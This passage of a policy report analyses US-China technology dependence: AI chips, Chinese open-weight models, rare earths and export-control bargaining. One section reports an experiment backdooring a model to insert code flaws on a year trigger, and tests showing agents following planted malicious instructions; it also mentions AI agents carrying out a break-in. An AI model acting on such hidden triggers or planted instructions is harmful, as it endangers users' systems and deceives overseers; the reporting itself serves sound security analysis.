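A complete halt to sales of foreign AI chips would harm China less today than it would have in 2022. Companies could run many of their existing models on domestic chips, though training would suffer. A halt to sales of foreign memory would hurt Huawei more than the number of chips affected suggests. About a third of the Ascend chips in Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 contain foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM), but they provide about 43 per cent of the computing power because they include the 910C, the most powerful of the three types.

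CXMT could remove much of that weakness by about 2028 if its expansion goes to plan. But it would use imported equipment, so China's dependence would shift again, from Samsung and SK Hynix to the companies that supply CXMT's factories. Those companies could disrupt production fastest by withholding parts, servicing or photoresist. China has the fewest ready substitutes for lithography machines, and will probably depend on foreign ones into the 2030s.

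## Do Chinese open-weight models create a new dependence on China?

Chinese developers look for foreign chips, but dependence can also run in the other direction, because companies outside China are building on Chinese AI models that anyone can download. The best open-weight models are now Chinese, and most leading American models are closed.

### Why Chinese developers publish their weights

A company that few foreigners have heard of can benefit commercially from giving away a model that cost millions of dollars to train. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, kept its flagship model closed in 2024 but switched to open weights after DeepSeek's open-weight R1 became famous. Li Zixuan, a product director there, said the company realised it could "expand the cake first" and earn money from its API later. Li also thought American customers would not accept an API from a Chinese company (Cheung and Wang,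 2026, *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*). Customers can run open weights on their own servers without sending their data to China.

The chip shortage gives Chinese developers another reason to release open-weight models. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* notes that limited access to chips makes it hard to serve users while also training the next model. When customers run a model on their own chips, the developer loses some revenue but can use more of its hardware for training.

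Outside developers also improve published models at no cost to the original company, usually by fine-tuning them (training them further on examples of a particular task). Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, compared 189 official American and Chinese releases with 1,792 models that others had derived from them. The best derived models repeatedly matched or beat the originals on standard tests. The advantage was largest for models with fewer than 10 billion weights and shrank as models grew, so Moonshot probably has less to gain from outsiders' work on Kimi K3. Some of the advantage is luck, because the best of many attempts tends to score well.

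Developers have made more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models, more than of any other model family on Hugging Face. In *Two Loops* (2026), the USCC, a commission that advises Congress on China, describes a feedback loop in which wide use leads to improvements that attract more users.

Published weights give Beijing some protection against American restrictions. Chinese chipmakers can adapt their products directly to a model, and ministries, banks and the armed forces can run it offline on secret data without relying on a provider that might cut them off. China's 2021–2025 five-year plan encouraged open-source communities, and in July 2026 Xi urged an AI conference in Shanghai to support open-source development.

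At the same conference, 29 countries became founding members of a new World AI Cooperation Organization, through which China promises to help developing countries obtain AI. Cheung and Wang quote Zhang Huibin, a Chinese law professor who expects countries that use Chinese models to "naturally accept the technical standards and governance norms" that come with them. This is one academic's hope, and a company can run Qwen without adopting any Chinese rules.

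Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy (2026) add in *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* that free models undermine the revenue of American laboratories. This is hard to distinguish from ordinary competition, since companies with weaker products often compete on price.

State support does not fully explain the releases, because some of China's largest companies withhold the weights of some models. ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed, and Alibaba sold Qwen 3 Max only through an API. Alibaba's technical staff reportedly wanted to publish all the weights, while its managers cared more about API revenue. The supply of free models therefore depends partly on business decisions that could change without an order from Beijing.

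### Did American restrictions encourage open models?

Jin and colleagues studied whether open AI development in China grew as American restrictions tightened. They used Chinese policy documents, records of model releases, research papers, US patents and activity on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. One of their measures was the number of "forks", which are copies of a code repository that developers make in their own accounts, often to modify the code.

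They counted forks of repositories related to language models in the weeks around the CHIPS Act of August 2022 and the chip controls of October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024. Compared with the week before each event, forks in the group they associated with China rose by an average of 0.143 per repository per week, or about one extra fork every seven weeks. In the American group the rise was 0.012, or about one every 83 weeks.

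The difference was largest around the export controls. Jin and colleagues also compared these repositories with others unrelated to language models to separate the effect from general changes in GitHub use. The pattern is consistent with Chinese developers turning to software they could run and modify themselves when access to foreign technology became less certain.

However, the study assigned forks to China or the United States by the time of day, without identifying where the developers were. It counted everything up to hour 17 as Chinese and everything later as American, so the Chinese group covers 18 hours of the day and the American group six. If those hours are in universal time, as GitHub's public records are, the Chinese group includes the working day in India, most of the working day in Europe and the morning in New York.

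If forks were spread evenly through the day, a uniform worldwide increase would look three times as large in the Chinese group. The measured increase was about 12 times as large, so the unequal hours probably don't explain all of it, but they still make the figures a poor measure of what developers in China did.

Even with accurate locations, the study would show only an association, and Jin and colleagues describe it as one. DeepSeek released V3 on 26 December 2024, less than four weeks after the last of the four events, and the model would have interested programmers whatever Washington had done. The study also covers only four events, and one of them, the CHIPS Act, was mainly a subsidy programme. To isolate the effect of the controls, researchers would need to compare similar Chinese developers whom the controls did not affect, but the national rules applied to everyone at once.

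Jin and colleagues also found that American patent documents often mention Llama, ChatGPT and Claude but almost never Qwen or DeepSeek. In research papers, however, American and Chinese authors mention Chinese models at broadly similar rates, and researchers at American companies mention them too. Jin and colleagues infer that American companies use Chinese models in commercial work more than their patents show, and that the patents omit this use because lawyers are cautious about disclosing it.

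They may be right, but publication delays could explain part of the gap. American patent applications usually become public 18 months after filing, so an application for an invention that used R1, released in January 2025, might not have become public before the middle of 2026. ChatGPT and Llama had been available for much longer. Companies may also have tried Chinese models in research and chosen others for their products.

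### How many companies use Chinese models?

Downloads of Chinese open models overtook downloads of American ones for the first time in 2025, according to Cheung and Wang. Downloads are only a rough guide to use, because someone may download a model and never run it, while a company may answer millions of questions with a single copy on its servers.

Interviews with American businesses suggest interest in open-weight models but limited use. *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches* (Kulp, 2026) reported in August that open-weight models of any origin were "far from the norm" in companies, though they were more popular in highly regulated industries. SmartBear, a software company, was testing whether it could save money by sending some of its prompts to an open-weight model. Scott Likens, the chief AI engineer at the consultancy PwC, said clients often asked about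 them but he did not see them in use at scale.

Pritchard (2026), in *Chinese AI Models*, gives a far higher figure, saying that Chinese models handle 46 per cent of the tokens American enterprises use. This is difficult to reconcile with Kulp's interviews, and it is a share of tokens, not of companies or spending. Pritchard also says the Chinese models are 36 to 55 times cheaper, and at those prices 46 per cent of the tokens would account for about 2 per cent of spending.

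A few uses are well documented:

- Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that the company relied heavily on Qwen for its customer service agent.
- The American company Cursor acknowledged in March 2026 that it had built its coding model Composer 2 on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which it had not mentioned at the launch.
- Singapore's national AI programme built a model on Qwen.
- Hugging Face used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 in July 2026 to investigate a break-in by OpenAI's AI agents.

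Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers after closed models refused to help because they could not distinguish an attacker from a defender (吴, 2026). *记者手记丨中国AI模型促使美国业界更重视开源生态* is a reporter's account for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua and cites Nvidia. Both Xinhua and Nvidia have an interest in promoting open models, but the case shows that price is not the only reason to use one.

Cursor's example gives some support to the suspicion that American companies use Chinese models without advertising it. Nobody knows how common this is.

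### Could China cut users off?

Neither Beijing nor a Chinese developer can switch off a model that someone has already downloaded. Users of closed American models can lose access, as the June 2026 order against Anthropic showed. A Canadian company that runs Qwen on its own computers is safer from such an interruption than one that relies on Claude.

This protection applies only to companies that control a copy. Moonshot or the Chinese government can at any time cut off a business that uses Kimi K3 through Moonshot's API. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) distinguishes between obtaining a model and being able to use it. Few businesses have enough chips to run the full Kimi K3 themselves, so in practice many would rent a copy from a cloud provider. If that provider is American, Beijing has no direct way to interrupt the service.

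Users depend on Chinese suppliers to the extent that replacing them would be slow or expensive. Several Chinese companies compete to offer open models, but Beijing has authority over all of them, so supply is more concentrated than it looks. However, there are many substitutes. Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026) estimates that Chinese models offer about 90 per cent of an American model's capabilities at a fraction of the cost. An American company that lost access to new Chinese models could buy a better American one, and the main drawback would be the higher price.

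A company that switches from a Chinese model it has fine-tuned would have to fine-tune and test the replacement, and its engineers would need time to learn the new model's weaknesses. For most uses this would presumably take weeks or months, whereas replacing Chinese rare-earth magnets may take years.

The case for dependence is stronger for future models than for those already downloaded, which keep working but do not improve. If the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index kept rising at its recent rate, an open model that starts 8 points behind the best closed model would be about 22 points behind a year later. Users would notice the gap most in programming and cybersecurity, where rivals or attackers may be using newer models. Someone who uses a model to sort customer emails might not need a replacement for years.

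Beijing can stop new releases, and Chinese scholars are discussing when it should. At a meeting convened by a Chinese court in May 2026, Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed that developers should only have to register basic open-source technology, but that more advanced technology should face export controls and a security assessment. Developers would in principle not publish technology that bears on national security. Cheung and Wang found support for this kind of scheme among legal scholars and in state media, but no legislation that would adopt it.

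Xi's speech in Shanghai left room for both open releases and tighter control. He promoted open source, and The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) reports that he also called for monitoring and emergency response systems for AI. The October draft of China's export catalogue is more permissive for now, because it offers automatic licences for open-source releases.

Halting releases of new models would be a weak form of coercion, at least against the United States. American users would keep the models they had, and other developers would have time to build replacements. Beijing would lose some of the influence it is seeking in developing countries, and Chinese companies would lose one of their best ways to attract foreign customers. Beijing is more likely to withhold the most capable models for security reasons than to stop all releases as a threat.

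American policy could also interrupt the supply of new Chinese models. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* reports that Washington and American AI companies are restricting the chips and model access that Chinese developers use. If those restrictions work, American companies that build on Chinese models will get fewer new ones.

### Security flaws and political bias

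Users of a Chinese model also rely on its developer to have trained it safely. They cannot fully check this even with the weights, because no one can read weights the way an engineer reads source code. In a 2024 experiment, Anthropic researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. A buyer who tested that model without the trigger would not have found the problem.

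The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation published tests of three DeepSeek models in September 2025. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they were working on. The center also found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models.

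The result about planted instructions matters most to a business, because an outsider could use such instructions to make the company's own agent send out passwords or run harmful software. The 94 per cent figure describes what the model will do for someone who wants to misuse it. Weak refusals can even help a legitimate user, as Hugging Face's experience with a different Chinese model suggests.

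The center is part of the Commerce Department, which also promotes American AI, but its interest in the outcome is unlikely to explain differences this large. The tests show poor safeguards rather than deliberate sabotage. They are also more than a year old and provide little evidence about Kimi K3 or GLM-5.4.

A company can reduce some of these risks by fine-tuning a model on other material, filtering its answers and limiting what an agent may do. Political bias is harder to remove from a model that many people use to look up facts, because it may appear in what the model leaves out. Such bias matters much less in a model that writes code.

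### American restrictions on Chinese models

The US government has not banned American companies from using Chinese models. The restrictions mostly apply to governments and their suppliers. Texas, New York and Virginia barred DeepSeek from state government devices in early 2025, and the defence act for 2026 required the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's AI from its systems.

*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) describes broader restrictions that Congress is considering. The China FIREWALL Act, introduced in the House on 1 October 2026, would stop federal agencies from using AI models from "foreign entities of concern" or buying software that relies on those models. It allows limited exceptions, including for security research. The Senate's proposed defence bill for 2027, as it stood in October, would extend the Pentagon's restrictions to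 models from ten Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Moonshot and Tencent.

The Senate proposal would also cover any model "substantially derived" from a restricted one through fine-tuning, distillation or merging. Without that provision, a contractor could rename a modified copy of Qwen and sell it to the Pentagon. But officials would have to decide how much modification makes a model new, and would often depend on the contractor to disclose the model's origin. A contractor might stop using Chinese models altogether rather than keep separate products for government and private customers.

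By July 2026, some people in Washington were discussing a ban on models based on country of origin, or compulsory labels. *Why Chinese open-source AI models are indispensable to U.S. tech players* (2026), a commentary in the Chinese state newspaper People's Daily, says nearly 200 American start-ups wrote to the government to oppose restrictions on their use of Chinese models. In a separate statement, 32 companies and industry groups, including Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI, asked policymakers to support open weights in general. According to Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026), the signatories said such models reduce dependence on a single provider, but conceded that they carry "real and distinct risks".

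Commey's work helps explain the possible drawbacks of a general ban. It concerns developers who withhold their own models, but the reasoning also applies to a government that forbids the use of foreign ones. Restriction delays only people who cannot get a comparable model elsewhere. Commey assumes that members of a group find substitutes at a constant rate *λ* per year, so the share still without one after *t* years is e^(−*λt*).

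Commey assumes illustrative substitution rates of 0.70 for defenders and 0.95 for sophisticated attackers, which would leave 50 per cent of defenders and 39 per cent of attackers without a substitute after a year. Large American companies could replace a Chinese model much faster than this. A ban on published weights would widen the gap between defenders and attackers, because a hospital's security team would obey it and a criminal group would not. A rule limited to military systems avoids most of this problem, since the Pentagon can afford alternatives and has more to lose from a hidden flaw.

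### American open-weight alternatives

The United States can reduce its companies' reliance on future Chinese releases by publishing competitive models of its own. OpenAI released two open-weight models in August 2025, and the Department of Energy has started a Genesis Open Models Initiative for scientific research.

Reflection AI, an American start-up, published its first open-weight model, Beam, in October 2026. Beam has 501 billion weights and uses 23 billion of them at a time. At 8 bits each, the weights would fit on one server with eight H100s, which means many more companies could run Beam than Kimi K3. Before choosing Beam over a Chinese model, companies will want to know whether it performs as well on their own tasks.

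Nvidia has invested about $800 million in Reflection and was reportedly discussing closer involvement when Beam came out. In July it also helped found an alliance to develop open security tools. Nvidia can afford to support free models because the people who run them need chips. OpenAI and Anthropic earn much of their money by selling access to their best models, so publishing the weights would cost them far more. American open models may therefore keep trailing American closed ones unless chip companies or the government pay for their development.

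## What does the United States still need from China?

China makes about 94 per cent of the world's high-strength permanent magnets, so an American company that could no longer buy them from China might have to stop production. A company that lost access to new Chinese AI models could switch to another developer's. The United States also relies on China for several metals used in chips and weapons and, to a lesser extent, for batteries, electrical equipment and older types of chips.

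### Rare earths, gallium and germanium

Rare earths are 17 metals with very similar chemical properties. Two of them, neodymium and praseodymium, go into the powerful magnets in electric motors, hard drives and guided missiles. Small amounts of dysprosium or terbium, two of the scarcer "heavy" rare earths, keep those magnets working at high temperatures. Manufacturers use gallium in radar and in chips that control electric power, and germanium in fibre-optic cables and infrared sensors.

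The shares in the table come from Teer (2026), in *Beijing's Critical Raw Material Weapon*, a study for the European Union's security research institute.

| Input | China's share of mining | China's share of processing | Outlook for a replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| All rare earths | 69% | Over 90% of refining, 94% of magnets | Into the 2030s |
| Heavy rare earths | 84% (dysprosium) | 99–100% of refining | Into the 2030s |
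| Gallium | A by-product of alumina, with no mines of its own | 98% or more | Partial by 2030 |
| Germanium | A by-product of zinc (32%) and coal ash (about half) | 74% | New American smelter from 2029 |

Mining is the easiest stage of rare earth production to replace. American mines in California and Georgia produced 51,000 tonnes in 2025, compared with China's 270,000, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Rare Earth Elements and U.S. Supply Chains*. Refiners then have to separate metals that are chemically almost identical, usually by passing a solution through a long series of tanks. If each tank increased the ratio of one metal to the other by half, an equal mixture of two metals would need 13 tanks to reach a purity of about 99.5 per cent. A real plant may need hundreds because it has to recover several metals.

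Other factories then turn the oxides into metal, alloy and finally magnets, and China dominates those stages too. Teer cites an International Energy Agency forecast for 2035 that counts every planned project. In that forecast, suppliers outside China meet half of non-Chinese demand for mined rare earths, a quarter of the demand for refined ones and a fifth of the demand for magnets.

Trade statistics can make American supplies look more diverse than they are. *Rare Earths (Heavy)*, a US government data sheet by Johnston, reports that Germany provided 51 per cent of American imports of erbium, a heavy rare earth used in fibre optics, but made it from materials produced elsewhere. The U.S. Geological Survey's *Rare Earths* (2026) makes a similar point about imports from Estonia, Japan and Malaysia.

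### Batteries, grid equipment and older chips

Data centres use batteries to keep running through power cuts, and China processes about 95 per cent of the graphite used in those batteries. It also refines roughly 70 per cent of the world's lithium and 77 per cent of its cobalt. A battery factory takes only two or three years to build, but a new American one would probably still need Chinese graphite.

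Grid equipment is scarce, but China has less control over the supply. In 2025 American buyers often waited more than two years for a large transformer, and many came from South Korea, Mexico and Europe. Losing Chinese suppliers would lengthen the wait but would not stop deliveries.

Dependence on China for older-generation chips is harder to assess because many buyers do not know where their chips come from. A Commerce Department survey published in December 2024 found Chinese-made chips in about two-thirds of the American products it covered, and half of the companies did not know the origin of their chips. Factories in Taiwan, Europe and the United States make similar parts, but a carmaker has to test a replacement before using it and cannot ship a car that is missing even its cheapest chip.

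### How China built its licensing system

China's export control law of 2020 gave the commerce ministry powers much like those of BIS. The ministry keeps a list of controlled items and another of foreign organisations that may not receive them, and it separately bans exporters from supplying American military users. Exporters of a listed item apply for a licence and say who will use the item and for what.

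Beijing first used the system on a large scale in 2023. Teer (2025) observed that over the previous three years China had answered each new American technology restriction or tariff with controls of its own.

| Date announced | Chinese measure | American or allied measure before it |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Licences for gallium and germanium | Dutch controls on DUV machines, three days earlier |
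| October 2023 | Licences for more types of graphite | Revised chip controls, three days earlier |
| December 2024 | Ban on sending gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States | Controls on high-bandwidth memory, one day earlier |
| February 2025 | Licences for tungsten, indium and three other metals | A 10 per cent tariff on Chinese goods, the same day |
| April 2025 | Licences for seven rare earths and magnets containing them | "Reciprocal" tariffs, two days earlier |
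| October 2025 | Controls on five more rare earths, battery materials and some foreign-made goods | The Affiliates Rule, ten days earlier |

The timing strongly suggests retaliation, but Beijing must have prepared many of these measures in advance, since officials could hardly have drafted them in one to three days. China also began licensing antimony exports in 2024 without an obvious American provocation.

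China can enforce its controls without allies because its customs officers can stop a shipment of dysprosium at the port, while the United States has to persuade the Dutch and Japanese governments to restrict chipmaking machines made in their countries. But China also faces a diversion problem. If it had cut off only the United States in April 2025, buyers in other countries could have resold the materials to American weapons makers. Teer thinks this may be why China sharply reduced supplies to almost every country.

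China let exports of most materials recover later in 2025, though to lower levels than before. A complete halt would have done far more damage and given the United States and the European Union a much stronger reason to pay for alternatives. The International Energy Agency estimates that losing all Chinese rare earths and magnets would cost the two economies nearly $3.5 trillion a year. Limited supplies keep foreign factories running but make it hard for them to build up stocks.

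The applications also give Beijing information. Teer reports that Chinese officials demanded details of production sites, products and industrial customers, which they could use to map foreign defence suppliers. Washington gains similar information from its chip licences, and both cases fit the theory of weaponised interdependence.

### The October 2025 escalation and Nexperia

The controls that China announced on 9 October 2025 extended its authority to goods made abroad. Foreign companies would have needed a Chinese licence to export certain products if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 per cent of their value. The usual American threshold for sales to a listed Chinese firm is 25 per cent. Beijing also planned to review rare earths case by case if they were meant for making chips of the 14-nanometre generation or better, close to the level at which American equipment controls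 begin.

Another dispute had started days earlier over much simpler chips. Nexperia, a Dutch company owned by China's Wingtech, makes basic diodes and transistors that cost a few cents each. Wingtech had been on the Entity List since December 2024, and the Affiliates Rule of 29 September extended the same restrictions to companies Wingtech owned. The next day the Dutch government took control of major decisions at Nexperia, saying it feared that the Chinese chief executive was moving technology and production out of Europe. Dutch court papers later showed that American officials had warned in June that the chief executive would probably have to be replaced if Nexperia wanted an exemption from the rule.

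On 4 October Beijing barred Nexperia's Chinese operations from exporting. The company made most of its silicon wafers in Europe but sent about 70 per cent of its output to China for packaging, so its European factories could not finish their own chips. Honda had to halt a car plant in Mexico and cut production in the United States and Canada. Other companies made equivalent parts, but carmakers could not test and buy enough of them in a few weeks.

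China began exempting chips for civilian use in November, and the Dutch government suspended its order later that month, but the dispute between Nexperia's European and Chinese arms continued. Carmakers had depended on the chips because they could not replace them quickly, even though the chips were a very small part of their costs.

### The truce and the deadlines of November 2026

Trump responded to the October controls by threatening an extra 100 per cent tariff and restrictions on critical software. He and Xi then met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025 and agreed to a truce. China suspended its October measures for a year, and the United States suspended the Affiliates Rule for the same period. China also suspended its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States.

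The truce left in place China's April 2025 requirement that exporters obtain licences for seven rare earths. The seven include dysprosium and terbium, which Western manufacturers find hardest to replace. According to Johnston, however, China had begun issuing general licences to selected exporters by December 2025.

When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the White House announced that China would address shortages of yttrium, scandium, neodymium and indium. *From Industrial Policy to Coercion*, a briefing on American exposure to Chinese rare earths, notes that Washington had to negotiate for this access. In August, Chinese magnet exports to the United States fell to 512 tonnes, 20 per cent less than in July and 13 per cent less than a year earlier, according to MiningMX's *China rare earth exports to US fall ahead of summit* (2026). One month's figure is not enough to show that Beijing was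 withholding supplies.

Xi's visit to Washington in September brought a longer trade truce but no settlement. *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026) reports that Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, announced a two-month extension on 23 September to allow talks on a "bigger deal". In October, Fulco wrote in *US Grapples With China-Linked Critical Minerals Shortfall Left Unresolved By Trump-Xi Summit* that Trump and Xi had made no progress on minerals.

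Both governments carried out the extension on 9 November 2026. China's commerce ministry extended its suspension of new rare earth controls until 10 January 2027 in a short statement that gave no other details (AsiaOne, *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*, 2026). China also continued its suspension of extra tariffs, port fees and restrictions on a number of American companies (Ma, *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures*, 2026).

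The American notice, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026), sets the same date for the Affiliates Rule. The bureau has suspended the rule without repealing it, so the restrictions on subsidiaries will return in January unless the bureau acts again. An exporter signing a contract for delivery in February therefore has to find out now who owns the buyer.

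Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The talks changed no tariffs (China Briefing, *Shenzhen APEC 2026*, 2026) and left the disputes over AI chips and export controls open (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). Five days later, Beijing extended the suspension of its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony until 27 January. It still bans the export of dual-use goods to American military users (Global Times, *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals*, 2026).

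### Did the pressure change American chip policy?

Teer says China's mineral restrictions led the United States to lower tariffs, stop imposing new technology controls and remove some existing ones. Bresnick agrees, writing that the rare-earth controls "spooked" Washington into seeking a détente. The evidence that China's restrictions had this effect is much stronger for some American decisions than for others.

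The evidence of an exchange is strongest for the brief ban on selling chip design software to China in 2025. Washington imposed the ban while American manufacturers were running short of magnets, and lifted it after Beijing agreed to approve more rare-earth exports. The suspension of the Affiliates Rule was also clearly part of an exchange, because the two governments suspended their measures together and later extended both suspensions on the same day.

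In July 2025, the United States decided to allow sales of Nvidia's H20. Lutnick linked the decision to minerals, telling reporters "we put that in the trade deal with the magnets". But Huang's lobbying and Lutnick's hope of keeping Chinese developers reliant on American technology could also explain it.

Chinese pressure explains the H200 decision of December 2025 less well. Beijing kept the chip out for months after Trump offered it, which would be odd if Chinese negotiators had pushed for it. Nvidia's lobbying and the prospect of revenue for the US government are enough to explain the decision. The truce may still have made the decision easier, because US officials were trying to avoid new quarrels with Beijing.

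Part of the effect may be that Washington held back some measures. The Center for a New American Security's *U.S.-China Competition Accelerates Across the Tech Stack* (2026) reports that the administration did not impose new export controls or sanctions over Chinese cyber-espionage for fear of upsetting the truce. The Commerce Department also withdrew a plan to restrict Chinese drones. But Congress passed a law limiting American investment in Chinese technology, and the telecoms regulator restricted new drones from every foreign country, which avoided singling out China.

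The November 2026 rule on foreign data centres is the best evidence that China's pressure over minerals has limits. The rule took effect on the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, although China still required the export licences it introduced in April 2025 and American manufacturers still had few substitutes for Chinese minerals. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls it the first policy response to the Nvidia smuggling scandal, and Morrison Foerster report that intense congressional oversight is expected. Domestic politics could therefore push the administration to tighten controls despite the risk of Chinese retaliation.

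In the days that followed, Beijing extended the suspension of its metals ban rather than restricting mineral exports in retaliation. Chinese officials may have decided that access to foreign data centres was not worth ending the truce over, or they may be saving the threat for January.

China's pressure seems to have worked best against recent measures that Washington could drop quickly. It has not secured access to EUV machines or to the high-bandwidth memory that BIS restricted in December 2024, though China needs both more than it needs the H20.

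### How far the United States has reduced its exposure

American governments have long known about the dependence on Chinese rare earths, but private investors had good reason not to fund new producers. When prices fell after a boom in the early 2010s, partly because of Chinese overproduction, the owner of the California mine, Molycorp, went bankrupt. Any new producer has to worry that Chinese companies will increase output and push prices below its costs. China also stockpiled about 948 tonnes of gallium between 2005 and 2020, nearly a third of all the gallium produced, according to Teer. It could use this stockpile to depress the price.

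In July 2025 the Pentagon tried to remove this risk for MP Materials, the mine's present owner. It bought $400 million of the company's shares and guaranteed it $110 a kilogram for neodymium and praseodymium for ten years. If the market price were $70, the government would pay the other $40. The Pentagon also promised that all the magnets from a planned second factory would have buyers for ten years. The deal protects only MP Materials, so its American competitors still face the risk that ruined Molycorp.

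The table separates what was working by the latest available date from what companies and governments have promised.

| Input | Working capacity | Announced capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Neodymium and praseodymium | Enough for 42% of American demand in September 2026 | Just over three-quarters of demand within five years |
| Heavy rare earths | No sustained commercial-scale refining in 2025 | A separation plant in California, with a $150 million federal loan |
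| Magnets | MP Materials' first factory, designed for about 1,000 tonnes a year initially | 10,000 tonnes a year after the second factory, due to start in 2028 |
| Gallium and germanium | No primary gallium production in 2025; some germanium recycling | A $7.4 billion smelter in Tennessee, opening in phases from 2029 |
| Older-generation chips | A new Texas Instruments factory, producing since December 2025 | Further factories with CHIPS Act money |

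The clearest success is the output of neodymium and praseodymium, which has more than tripled since Trump returned to office, according to data from the consultancy Benchmark Mineral Intelligence cited in *Analysis-China's rare earths dominance to overshadow Trump's talks with Xi* (Gleason, 2026). Gleason still expects the United States to rely on China for rare earths well into the 2030s, because producing these two light rare earths doesn't provide dysprosium or finished magnets.

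At the August 2026 rate, the United States would import about 6,100 tonnes of Chinese magnets a year. MP Materials' two factories could in theory replace all of these imports by the end of the decade, though many more magnets arrive inside finished goods. That schedule may slip. *Trump faces China rare earth dependence as US mining projects lag* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reported in November that delays to mining projects were leaving American industry dependent on China.

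The United States has also looked for supplies abroad. In October 2025 it signed an agreement with Australia covering projects worth about $8.5 billion. The following month its development bank approved a $465 million loan to expand a Brazilian mine unusually rich in dysprosium and terbium. Australia's Lynas, which mines about 7 per cent of the world's rare earths, plans another plant in Malaysia for heavy rare earths. These projects add to the world's supply, but not all of the added supply will go to American buyers. Japan helped finance Lynas from 2011, and the Japanese trading company that invested in Lynas began importing its heavy rare earths in October 2025.

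Tariffs have so far done little to reduce US dependence on China. The United States has charged a 50 per cent tariff on Chinese chips since January 2025, but it doesn't cover the many chips that arrive inside products such as washing machines or cars. In December 2025 the Trump administration announced a further tariff on older-generation Chinese chips and set it at zero until June 2027. A January 2026 proclamation on processed minerals ordered negotiations with foreign suppliers before any tariff.

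A stockpile could help sooner than a new refinery. In February 2026 Trump announced Project Vault, a reserve backed by a $10 billion government loan. The U.S. Geological Survey describes it as focused on rare earths, lithium, nickel and similar metals. Stockpiling heavy rare earths would be cheap. The United States imported only about 100 tonnes of their compounds and metals in 2025, which would have cost roughly $100 million even if all of it had been terbium, at about $1,010 a kilogram. The government had no stockpile of them at the time, and building one now would mean buying mostly from China, which can refuse export licences.

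## What has decoupling done to innovation and company performance?

Export restrictions make companies lose customers and suppliers. They may also change how much companies invent and how much the two countries learn from each other. Researchers have looked for these effects in patents and company accounts, but most of their data predate the October 2022 chip controls.

### Measuring decoupling with patent citations

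A patent cites earlier patents for related inventions. If Chinese and American patents often cite each other, engineers in the two countries are probably building on each other's work. Han, Jiang and Mei (2020) used these citations to measure decoupling in *Mapping U.S.-China Technology Decoupling, Innovation, and Firm Performance*. Some of their findings changed between the revised draft of January 2022 and the final article, published in *Management Science* in 2024.

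The calculation starts with two rates. *C* measures how readily Chinese patents cite American patents rather than Chinese ones:

*C* = (citations of American patents ÷ number of American patents) ÷ (citations of Chinese patents ÷ number of Chinese patents)

*U* is the same calculation for American patents, with the countries reversed. Dividing by the number of patents allows for the fact that a country with more patents will attract more citations. The two scores follow from these rates:

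Decoupling = 1 − (*C* + *U*) ÷ 2

Dependence = *C* − *U*

As an invented example, suppose a field has 1,000 Chinese patents and 2,000 American ones, and that new patents make these citations in one year:

| | Citations of Chinese patents | Citations of American patents |
|---|---|---|
| In new Chinese patents | 400 | 160 |
| In new American patents | 25 | 1,000 |

*C* = (160 ÷ 2,000) ÷ (400 ÷ 1,000) = 0.2

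*U* = (25 ÷ 1,000) ÷ (1,000 ÷ 2,000) = 0.05

The decoupling score is 0.875 and the dependence score is 0.15. A decoupling score of 1 would mean that neither country cited the other's patents, and a score of 0 would mean that each cited the other's patents as readily as its own. A positive dependence score means that China draws more on American technology than the United States does on Chinese technology. Two countries can become more integrated while one grows less dependent on the other. For example, if American inventors began citing Chinese patents more often and *U* rose to 0.2, decoupling would fall to 0.8 and dependence would fall to zero.

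"Dependence" here means drawing on another country's ideas, which is different from needing a supplier that would be hard to replace. Huawei, for example, could keep citing American patents after it lost access to American chips. Han and colleagues acknowledge that their scores do not directly measure how far supply chains have separated.

By these scores, the two countries have become more integrated since 2000. China's dependence rose until about 2009 and then declined. The draft used data up to 2019 and found signs of renewed decoupling from 2018, though the period was too short to be sure. The April 2026 summary, which covers data up to 2021, still describes the main trend as integration.

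However, the decoupling score fell by only about 0.07 between 2000 and 2019. It averaged 0.93, compared with 0.51 between the United States and the European Union. American and Chinese inventors had begun to use more of each other's work but were still far from sharing a single technology system.

The United States led in virtually all technology fields in 2000, but by 2019 China led in about 43 per cent of them, including drones. Semiconductors were among the high-tech fields where China remained most dependent, although its dependence was falling. Neural networks and cloud computing were already more decoupled than most older technologies years before the United States restricted AI chips, so export controls cannot explain that early separation. Han and colleagues suggest geopolitical sensitivities and different laws as causes, and cite Google's decision to drop a cloud project in China,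 partly because of data rules.

### Does decoupling make China more dependent later?

The draft also reports a feedback loop between decoupling and China's dependence. When China's dependence in a field was low, decoupling tended to be higher a year later. High decoupling tended to be followed two years later by higher dependence, which in turn predicted less decoupling.

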